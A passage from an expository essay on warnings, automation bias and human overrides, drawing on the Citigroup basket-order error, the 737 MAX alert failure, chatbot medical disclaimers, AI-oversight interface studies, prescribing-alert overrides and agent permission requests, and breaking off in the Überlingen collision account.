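Monitoring staff could still have intervened. The team that normally watched this desk's trades was on leave, and a desk that mainly served outside clients was covering. The covering desk received 284 alerts about orders of more than $25 million each and escalated none. As share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why. A separate risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the PRA. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply and followed up four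 hours later.

By then the trader had found the error. At 09:07, a different risk screen showed the trader a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly, where the trader had expected a positive one of about $1.1 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. A major European share index had fallen by just over 4% in the first five minutes of trading in the basket, and the firm lost $48 million.

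The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA accepted that the trader's typing mistake was the immediate cause, but held the firm responsible for controls that should have stopped the order. It criticised warnings that traders could easily click through, and the FCA found the pop-up poorly designed. Both notices concern only the firm, so they don't settle whether the trader was also at fault. Within two weeks of the incident, the firm had added a $4 billion hard block on baskets and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

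### The missing alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

One of the warnings on Lion Air Flight 610 did not work, so the pilots could not read it. On 29 October 2018 their Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a report by Australia's transport safety bureau.

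Sensors on the aircraft measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. An "AOA disagree" alert is supposed to warn the pilots if the left and right sensors give different readings. A false reading could also activate MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not told the pilots that MCAS existed.

A US House committee investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months and released a final report, written by its majority staff, with *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Business Jet Traveler reported the committee's findings that the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet, even though it was certified as a standard feature, and that Boeing had failed to disclose this. Boeing had drafted a notice to customers but never sent it, according to the committee's findings in HeraldNet's *Lawmakers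 rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max*.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that Boeing had not correctly enabled the alert during development, and listed this among the factors that contributed to the crash. The message was also missing on the aircraft's previous flight, which had trouble with the same kind of sensor reading, so the engineer who worked on the aircraft afterwards had less information to help find the faulty sensor.

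It is less clear whether the alert would have helped the pilots on the final flight. The alert would have shown that two sensors disagreed, but not that MCAS was acting on a false reading or how to stop it. A crew that began with the checklist for this alert might also have been slower to respond to the other problems. The strongest case for the alert is therefore that it could have led to a repair before that flight.

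The House committee also criticised Boeing for withholding test results on response times. In a flight simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, whereas federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. If a design relies on a four-second response, pilots need to be able to understand the warning in much less time than that.

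If a log shows no alert, the sensors may have agreed or the alert may have been broken, so an investigator has to establish that the alert worked on that aircraft before asking why the crew did not respond. The FAA's guidance similarly recommends that manufacturers, at the design stage, assess the failure of a system together with the failure of the alert meant to report it.

### Disclaimers in chatbot answers

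Some warnings disappear gradually. Chatbots used to say in many medical answers that they were not doctors. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models from five companies still did so. It used 500 health questions that people commonly search for online (100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results), along with 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images.

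Between February and April 2025, the researchers gave each model every item three times. They then searched the answers for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers to the written questions. The average was 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. Because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, the starting point of the trend is less certain than the later fall. Disclaimers also varied by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can also be dangerous.

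Sharma and colleagues report that the share of image answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging its rates with those of the other three 2025 models, which included almost no disclaimers, gives about 10%. Disclaimers still became rarer, but probably by less than reported.

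The researchers reached the models through programming interfaces and asked one question at a time, so they could have missed a fixed notice on a chatbot's website or a caution later in a conversation. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the figures don't describe models in use in late 2026. The more accurate models also gave fewer disclaimers with images (a correlation of −0.64). Newer models tend to differ from older ones in both accuracy and use of disclaimers, so the correlation doesn't show that companies removed disclaimers because accuracy had improved.

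The study measured only the chatbots' answers, so it doesn't show whether the decline makes people less safe. That depends on whether disclaimers change what people do, and a generic disclaimer may not have much effect. If 5% of a chatbot's medical answers contain a serious error and every answer carries the same disclaimer, the disclaimer's positive predictive value is 5%, and it doesn't help the reader find the wrong answers. The standard cautions that a Wisconsin court ordered for criminal risk scores in *State v. Loomis* have the same limitation. A disclaimer may still inform a first-time user, but probably not someone who has read it many times.

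The definition of a disclaimer also matters here. It included "I am not a doctor", which leaves the reader to work out what to do, but excluded "Ask a pharmacist before taking these two drugs together", which specifies an action and a deadline. A chatbot could therefore have lost its disclaimers while its answers became more useful as warnings.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, with wording that reflects how serious the case is. Adapting the wording is promising, but putting a disclaimer in every answer risks alert fatigue. To test this directly, researchers would randomly assign people to get answers with a generic disclaimer, a specific one or none. Some of the answers would be wrong, and the researchers would count how many people checked before acting.

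### Interfaces for people who oversee AI

Experts who check an AI system's work have a related problem, because they may not know which outputs deserve attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Each group had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each. Many participants tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for points the system had wrongly awarded, using what they knew of its weaknesses, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

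The participants then designed their ideal interfaces on paper. They wanted a clear account of their role, to know how the system reached its grades, to contribute meaningfully to the work, and to have contact with other overseers. The researchers combined these wishes with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve design recommendations. The workshops are good evidence of what overseers want, but paper prototypes can't show whether the interfaces would help people catch more grading errors.

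In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed real oversight work for three months. Eight university tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and used four questionnaires. They then made six changes to the interface, and the tutors used the revised version for the final weeks.

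The tutors found the task repetitive. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made it more stimulating, and they valued the sense of community they got from a feature for sharing cases. They remained unsure whether their corrections had any effect, and they had reason to be, since the course used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The researchers conclude that an interface can't give overseers a sense of impact if the organisation doesn't act on what they report.

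The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the new interface from that of three months' practice. Its questionnaires covered motivation, the work and ease of use, so they don't show whether the tutors found more of the assistant's mistakes. The tutors also read conversations only after they had ended, and a filter that helps with that work might be too slow for a nurse or pilot who has to respond in seconds.

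### Scrolling, reasons, delays and ranking

The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override warnings without scrolling through them. Forced scrolling is one of several ways to slow an operator down, and each has a drawback. The times below are illustrative and based on a doctor who sees 50 warnings a day.

| Measure | Benefit | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced scrolling | Puts every message on the screen | Depends on the length of the list | People can scroll without reading |
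| Required reason | Makes the operator think of a justification, and records it | 15 seconds each, or about 12 minutes a day | People may enter any text that the software accepts |
| Delay before the override button works | Interrupts an automatic click | 5 seconds each, or about 4 minutes a day | Slows urgent and correct overrides too |
| Ranking by seriousness | Shows the worst problem first | Almost none for the operator | A wrong ranking hides a real hazard |

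Forced scrolling would have done little to help the Citigroup trader. Scrolling through all 40 screens at two seconds each would have taken 80 seconds, but reading all 711 messages at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. The message about the total value was at the bottom and did not include the figure.

Requiring users to give a reason or wait is more useful if it is rare. If only two of the doctor's 50 daily warnings concern a possibly fatal dose, a five-second delay on those two adds ten seconds to her day. If all 50 had the same delay, she would learn to look away until the button works. In an emergency, even a short delay can harm the patient, so the designer also has to provide a faster route and decide who may use it.

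Ranking alerts takes more work in advance, because someone has to decide which problems are worst, but an unranked list had already contributed to a loss at Citigroup. In May 2018, one of its London desks had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. According to the PRA, the exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring software had not linked the two orders or ranked the alerts by size or urgency, and the monitoring team dealt with the alerts in sequence. The team saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction, but noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had ended. The unmatched purchase drove up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

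For the basket in 2022, a ranked window could have opened with this line: "Total order: $444 billion. Limit: $100 million." The other messages could have stayed below it. Ranking is safer than filtering in this respect, because an operator can still find a message that the software has ranked too low. Citigroup's risk team never received the 226 alerts that its software had filtered out.

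## How people respond to warnings and machine advice

Operators respond to the absence of a warning as well as to warnings. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguishes compliance, which means acting as a warning indicates, from reliance, which means skipping checks and precautions as long as no warning appears.

A careful operator would base compliance on the positive predictive value and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. These figures can differ widely. For the earlier detector with a 2% false-alarm rate, only 4.7% of the warnings were correct, but just one of the 97,903 silences was a missed hazard. An operator would therefore have good reason to doubt a warning but almost no reason to doubt silence. By this logic, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance.

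In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer had students look for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how informative the indicator was, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment. These warnings were hardest to ignore when they were integrated with the information the students were judging. An uninformative warning can therefore make decisions worse, especially when it is displayed prominently.

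### False alarms and misses compared

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured both responses in one experiment. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range, which changed with every trial. After some practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

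One group worked without help. The other groups heard a spoken alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and the researchers told them which errors to expect.

| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Response time after a true alarm | Detection score (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | – | – | 0.91 s (no alarm to hear) | 3.03 |
| Perfect alarm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
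| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Misses did not reduce compliance, since students with the miss-prone alarm responded as quickly when it sounded as those with a perfect one. False alarms made students take about four times as long to respond, although they still agreed with 93% of the true alarms. They seem to have checked the gauge before believing the alarm. In this experiment, "crying wolf" delayed responses more than it made students disregard the alarm, so anyone reading a log of response times alone would think the students less attentive than they were.

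Misses reduced reliance, as expected. Students with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge themselves and went along with the alarm's silence in only 5% of the failures it missed, but they tracked the target less well. False alarms also reduced reliance. The alarm that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent. But they tracked the target less accurately during those silent periods than students with the perfect alarm did, which suggests that they were still checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is poor. Students with the false alarms also detected failures less well than those with no alarm.

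Each group had only eight students, and the researchers excluded one of the 32 for unusually poor tracking. Each of the two faulty alarms made only one type of error, whereas most real systems make both. Hazards also appeared in half the trials, which is far more often than in real use. The results are therefore better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

### The first experiments on automation bias

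Much of the evidence on automation bias goes back to an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

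Half of the students had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters said the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right, and all the students with the aid later remembered that the gauges were accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

An error of omission is a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). An error of commission is following the aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Students with the aid did so in an average of 3.92 of six cases (65%). In Meyer's terms, they relied too much on the aid when it reported no problem and complied too readily with its instructions.

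Yet the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it gave wrong advice or none. A provider could truthfully say that such a product reduces errors, even though its users handle some events far worse than they would have alone. Both facts matter after an accident, because it is likely to involve one of the events that users handle worse with the aid.

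The students' opinions of the aid were a poor guide to how they used it. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still followed it when the gauges contradicted it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both types.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports on a simulator experiment in which professional pilots also followed a false message. They flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. When the alerting system falsely announced a fire, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. One could defend their action, because a real fire might do far more harm than the loss of one engine out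 of four. But the pilots themselves said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

### Second crew members and reminders to verify

Organisations often respond to automation bias by adding a second person or an instruction to check. Skitka tested both with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Skitka told some students they could verify the automated aid's instructions and others that they must. Another group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

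The second crew member and the word "Verify" made no measurable difference to errors of commission or omission. Training that explained these errors did reduce errors of commission. Students with that training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after being told that they must verify. The difference between ordinary training and being told to verify could be due to chance. No measure reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

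The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems while they monitored, so a second person with no other task might catch more, though real co-pilots have other duties too. The finding is a problem for a provider whose main safeguard is a line telling users to check every output, because these students had such a line on the screen each time and it did not help them.

Skitka's two types of error also call for different training. An operator who receives a wrong instruction can check it, but after a silent failure the operator has to look for a problem without any prompt.

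### Losing the practice that supervision needs

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason why this gets harder as systems improve. She pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts the designers cannot automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

An operator who seldom runs a process by hand becomes slower and clumsier at it and loses the working knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. But the system hands over control when something unusual has happened, so the operator then needs more skill than normal. Watching the process is no substitute for running it, and people find it very hard to stay attentive to a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the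 greatest investment in training.

Suppose an operator works 1,800 hours a year. If the system fails every 100 hours, the operator gets 18 chances a year to practise a takeover. If an improved version fails every 10,000 hours, the operator gets one chance about every five and a half years. The improved system is much safer overall, but its operator may be much less able to deal with a failure when one occurs.

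Bainbridge bases her conclusion on how skill and attention work, and it doesn't predict how fast a particular skill will fade. Employers can replace some of the lost practice with simulators or regular periods of manual work. Aviation Today predicts that pilots who sometimes switch off the computer to practise will monitor it better, but offers no measurements. Gaube and colleagues treat taking over from a failed system as the least demanding form of effective oversight, and even that requires a person who is aware of the situation. A deployer that buys a more reliable system and cuts the training budget because operators have less to do makes their takeovers worse.

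### Doctors given faulty AI advice

Recent trials have tested automation bias in doctors who use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examined whether doctors who had studied AI were still vulnerable when they could choose whether to use it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). They were randomly assigned to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors.

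About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course did not fully protect them, and because every participant had taken it, the trial couldn't show whether it helped. The trial also didn't include doctors working without AI, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect the benefit of good advice.

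Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy to significantly below the participants' unaided level. The review also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. That figure probably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

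Experience gives some protection against wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion* reports on an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

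| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the review, these percentages shouldn't be applied directly to clinics, because the researchers simulated the product. Users would also be unlikely to trust a product for long if it was wrong in 30% of cases. The ranking by experience is more useful than the exact figures. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that model-generated lists of possible diagnoses significantly helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased outputs greatly reduced the gains. The doctors with the most to gain from the advice may therefore be the least able to catch its errors, so a hospital that buys a system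 to support junior doctors can't assume they will check it reliably.

### Why doctors override prescribing alerts

The usual complaint about prescribing alerts is that doctors comply with them too little. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. That range is out of date because hospitals have since replaced or reconfigured much of the software. It also doesn't show whether the doctors were right to override the alerts.

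Nanji and colleagues (2014) addressed that question in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides to be appropriate. The average hides a large difference between types of alert:

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
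| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts, a difference that a hospital would miss if it looked only at override rates. Out of 100 alerts of each type, they inappropriately overrode about six for allergies and 69 for kidneys. Pressing doctors to accept more alerts of every type would therefore waste effort on allergies and could deny patients suitable drugs. Like most clinicians in this study, the doctor who confirmed amoxicillin for a patient with a childhood stomach upset overrode an allergy alert, and she was right for the same reason that they usually were.

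An appropriate override doesn't prove that the doctor considered the alert, since a doctor who dismissed every allergy alert unread would also have been right most of the time.

Making an alert harder to dismiss changes behaviour, but it can also delay treatment that patients need. Strom and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, tested a near-hard block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can increase its effect and cause bleeding. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the blocks, compared with 13.5% of alerts in the comparison group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two of whom needed the antibiotic and two the warfarin.

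A fall in the override rate is weak evidence that removing alerts worked. If doctors override 90 of 100 alerts and the hospital switches off 50 that they always overrode, the rate drops from 90% to 80% even though no doctor has changed a decision. A better test is whether doctors act on more of the alerts that concern real hazards, and whether fewer patients come to harm.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

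AI agents create a similar flow of decisions. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running commands. Many agents ask the user's permission before certain steps. A high approval rate alone is not enough to show that a user is careless.

A user's approval rate means little without an estimate of how many requests the user should have refused. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, five of them harmful. An attentive user refuses those five and approves 95%. An inattentive user who refuses five at random also approves 95%, but stops only 0.25 harmful requests on average. If only one of the 100 requests were harmful, a perfect user would approve 99%.

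Approval speed is also an unclear sign of whether a user has reviewed a request properly. A programmer can reasonably take only a second to approve a request to list the files in a folder, because the command is familiar and harmless, but a second is too short to review a 40-line script that deletes some of those files. A deployer could learn more by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that users ought to refuse and counting how many do.

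A user who approves a test request may still have read it. Gaube and colleagues note that catching a system's errors depends partly on how detectable they are. When a request displays a long command without its consequences, errors are hard to detect. Paying more attention won't help most users catch them, so the remedy is a better display. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" for a related reason. They argue that it misdescribes the causes of such errors and so leads organisations towards new training or procedures, which address only some of those causes.

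### What makes people check

One remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the machine's advice. If a radiologist records her own rating of a mammogram first, the suggestion can't shape how she first looks at the image. Comparing her first rating with her final one would also show whether the advice changed a right answer into a wrong one, which can't be learned from a log of final decisions alone. She may still abandon a correct rating once she sees the suggestion. The extra step also reduces the time the system was meant to save, but a hospital could require it for a random sample, say one case in 20, and still learn how its doctors perform without the advice. The method doesn't suit alarms that require action within seconds, such as some in a cockpit.

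Specific information about a system's errors seems to work better than a general caution. Skitka's students knew that their aid was imperfect and still followed most of its wrong instructions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. The design partly matched that of the earlier trial with 44 doctors, but every participant faced errors and the researchers varied the help they gave with spotting them. A randomly chosen group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating shown was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

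Doctors who saw a benchmark figure and traffic-light ratings alongside ChatGPT's recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the same doctors saw both the figure and the ratings, the trial can't show which of them helped. The traffic light is itself an automated warning that can be wrong. If all three models behind it share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green on a faulty recommendation, and doctors who have learned to depend on it may check that recommendation least.

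A more drastic approach is to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* as a way to protect groups of patients for whom a model is less accurate. They report that it can improve the joint performance of clinicians and AI. But a doctor may read a missing prediction as "low risk" unless the screen states that the system has no reliable prediction for this patient. Without that statement, the hospital could replace errors of commission, in which doctors follow bad advice, with errors of omission, in which they fail to act when they should.

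Training works best on errors that people can recognise. In Skitka's study, explaining automation bias to participants reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Practice cases with planted faults would teach trainees more than an explanation, because they would find out which errors they miss. But if half the advice in training is faulty and only 1% is faulty at work, trainees may learn to reject good advice.

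All of these measures take operators' time away from other tasks. Dixon and colleagues' students tracked the target less well when they had to watch the gauge themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations of the output do not consistently help and can even increase trust in wrong advice. A deployer can make checking easier, for example by showing the original blood test beside the diagnosis that depends on it. It can also calculate how long the checks will take before it assigns the work. If a proper check takes three minutes and a doctor receives 40 recommendations a day, she needs two hours. A hospital that allows her 20 minutes gives her time for about seven checks and has in effect decided to leave the other 33 recommendations unchecked.

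## How an override works and who should prevail

A doctor who has checked a recommendation and found it wrong still has to be able to stop it. An override works only if she has all of the following:

- access to a control that she can reach and that still responds when the rest of the system has failed
- authority to use it without waiting for permission or fearing punishment for a reasonable mistake
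- enough time to notice the problem, decide and act before the harm occurs
- information that doesn't come from the system she is checking
- a safe state for the system to enter once she has stopped it

An override can fail if any one of these five conditions is missing. Suppose each condition holds in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others. All five would then hold in only 59% of emergencies, so an override that reliably meets each condition would still fail about four times in ten.

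Access is the easiest condition to inspect because a button is visible. Authority is harder to inspect, since a nurse whose manager questions every paused infusion will hesitate to press the button even if it works. The need for independent information is easy to overlook. If the doctor treating the 18-kilogram girl checks the proposed dose against the weight on the same screen, the dose will look correct because she and the software are both using the mistyped figure. To catch the error, she needs to look at the girl, weigh her or check last month's record.

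### Why stopping is not always safe

An emergency stop can halt a printing press because the press is safe when it is standing still. An airliner in cruise has no equivalent state, since it needs speed to stay in the air and the nearest suitable runway may be half an hour away. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot has to start flying by hand at once, perhaps with the same false readings that caused the autopilot's errors.

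A car cannot stop safely everywhere. If it brakes hard in the fast lane at 110 km/h, a driver 50 metres behind will cover that gap in about 1.6 seconds. Engineers of self-driving vehicles therefore plan for a "minimal risk condition", such as a halt on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. The car may have to drive for another minute to get there, so some of its steering, braking and sensing must still work after a fault. If the fault is in the sensors that find the shoulder, a slow stop in the lane may be the best option left.

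Stopping a medical device can also cause harm. A patient whose blood pressure depends on a drug infusion may die if a nurse switches off a faulty pump. A better fallback would keep the infusion at the last safe rate and call for help. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply as of December 2026, likewise requires the stop function to halt the system in a safe state.

### Who is right when they disagree

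Even a working override leaves open when an operator should use it. Suppose a system makes a yes-or-no decision and is right 95% of the time, while the operator is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 760 | 40 |
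| Operator wrong | 190 | 10 |

They disagree in 230 cases, and the system is right in 190 of them, or about 83%. If s is the system's accuracy and h the operator's, the system's share of correct answers in disagreements is:

s(1 − h) / [s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)]

This share exceeds one half whenever the system is more accurate than the operator. An operator who knew only the two accuracy figures would then do best never to override.

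A warning can change which of them should prevail. Suppose the system marks 100 of the 1,000 cases as doubtful and is right in only 60% of them, while the operator is still right in 80%. Of those 100 cases, the system alone is right in 12 and the operator alone in 32. The system is therefore right in only about 27% of these 44 disagreements, and the operator should usually prevail. In the 900 unmarked cases, the system must be right 890 times to keep its overall accuracy at 95%, and it is right in about 96% of the disagreements there.

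| Rule for settling disagreements | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The operator always prevails | 800 |
| The operator prevails in a random half | 875 |
| The system always prevails | 950 |
| The operator prevails only in marked cases | 970 |

The last rule does better than either the system or the operator alone, because the warning shows the operator where to doubt the system. But the gain disappears if the marked cases are hard for people too. If the operator's accuracy also falls to 60% in those cases, the operator and the system are equally likely to be right when they disagree.

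An override also helps less when the operator and the system rely on the same information. Suppose the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the operator, who reads the same records, repeats 40 of them. If the operator is still right in 80% of all cases, the two disagree 170 times, and the operator is right in only 10 of those. Even perfect use of the override could then correct only 10 errors, rather than the 40 it could correct if the operator's errors were independent of the system's.

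The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose an operator who believes a machine is about to hurt someone has a 17% chance of being right, and failing to stop it would be ten times as bad as stopping it needlessly. The operator should stop it, because under the rule for warnings, any chance above 1 in 11, or about 9%, is enough.

### Five ways to decide who prevails

Designers can settle in advance how much weight the operator's decision gets.

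| Design | Who prevails | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The operator | Cases in which the operator knows things that the system doesn't | The operator can follow bad advice or ignore good advice |
| Soft block | The operator, after an extra step | Warnings that are often wrong but sometimes serious | The extra step becomes a habit |
| Hard block | The system | Actions that are almost never right | It also stops the rare correct exception |
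| Second person's approval | Both people must agree | Slow decisions that are costly or hard to reverse | The second person may approve without checking |
| Automatic intervention after an ignored warning | The operator at first, then the system | Hazards that leave only seconds, or an operator who can't respond | A false detection can itself cause harm |

The choice between a soft and a hard block depends on how often the blocked action is right. If 999 of 1,000 blocked orders for a dose are mistakes, and doctors wrongly override a soft block on one mistake in ten, about 100 dangerous doses go through. A hard block would stop those 100 but also refuse one legitimate order. If only 10% of 1,000 penicillin warnings are correct, the same override rate lets 10 dangerous orders through, but a hard block would refuse 900 legitimate ones. Soft blocks suit the penicillin orders better, but they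 don't always prevent errors. Citigroup's trader dismissed a whole list of soft blocks with one click, and the Tennessee nurse RaDonda Vaught used a drug cabinet's override before a fatal medication error in 2017.

Requiring a second person's approval can greatly reduce missed errors if the two people check independently. If each misses 20% of errors, together they miss 4%. But Skitka's paired students did no measurably better than those working alone, and a second person who sees a colleague's signature may assume that the colleague has already checked. A hospital can make the two checks more independent by having the second nurse calculate the dose before seeing the first nurse's answer. It also needs an emergency procedure for when no second person is available, with a review afterwards.

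Automatic emergency braking estimates how long the car will take to hit the obstacle ahead, sounds a warning, and brakes if the driver does nothing. To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a must start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before it would reach the obstacle. With firm braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h and about 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h. Waiting until then gives the driver as much time as possible to respond and avoids many needless interventions, but it leaves no margin for a wet road.

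The US Air Force uses the same principle in its F-16 fighters. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by the last safe moment, the system rolls the wings level and climbs, then hands control back. This protects pilots who lose consciousness in a hard turn and can't respond to a warning. The pilot can override the manoeuvre, because the system may be wrong. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. An automatic intervention of that kind needs better evidence than one sensor can provide.

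### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after their crews followed instructions from different sources. One was a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, many of them schoolchildren, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. All 71 people died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the collision from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

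Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground controllers. TCAS first announces nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

A centre in Zurich was controlling the aircraft, which were flying at the same height on crossing paths. One controller was handling all the centre's traffic because a colleague had gone to rest. He was working at two adjacent workstations on separate radio frequencies, and in the last five minutes he gave more attention to a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen.

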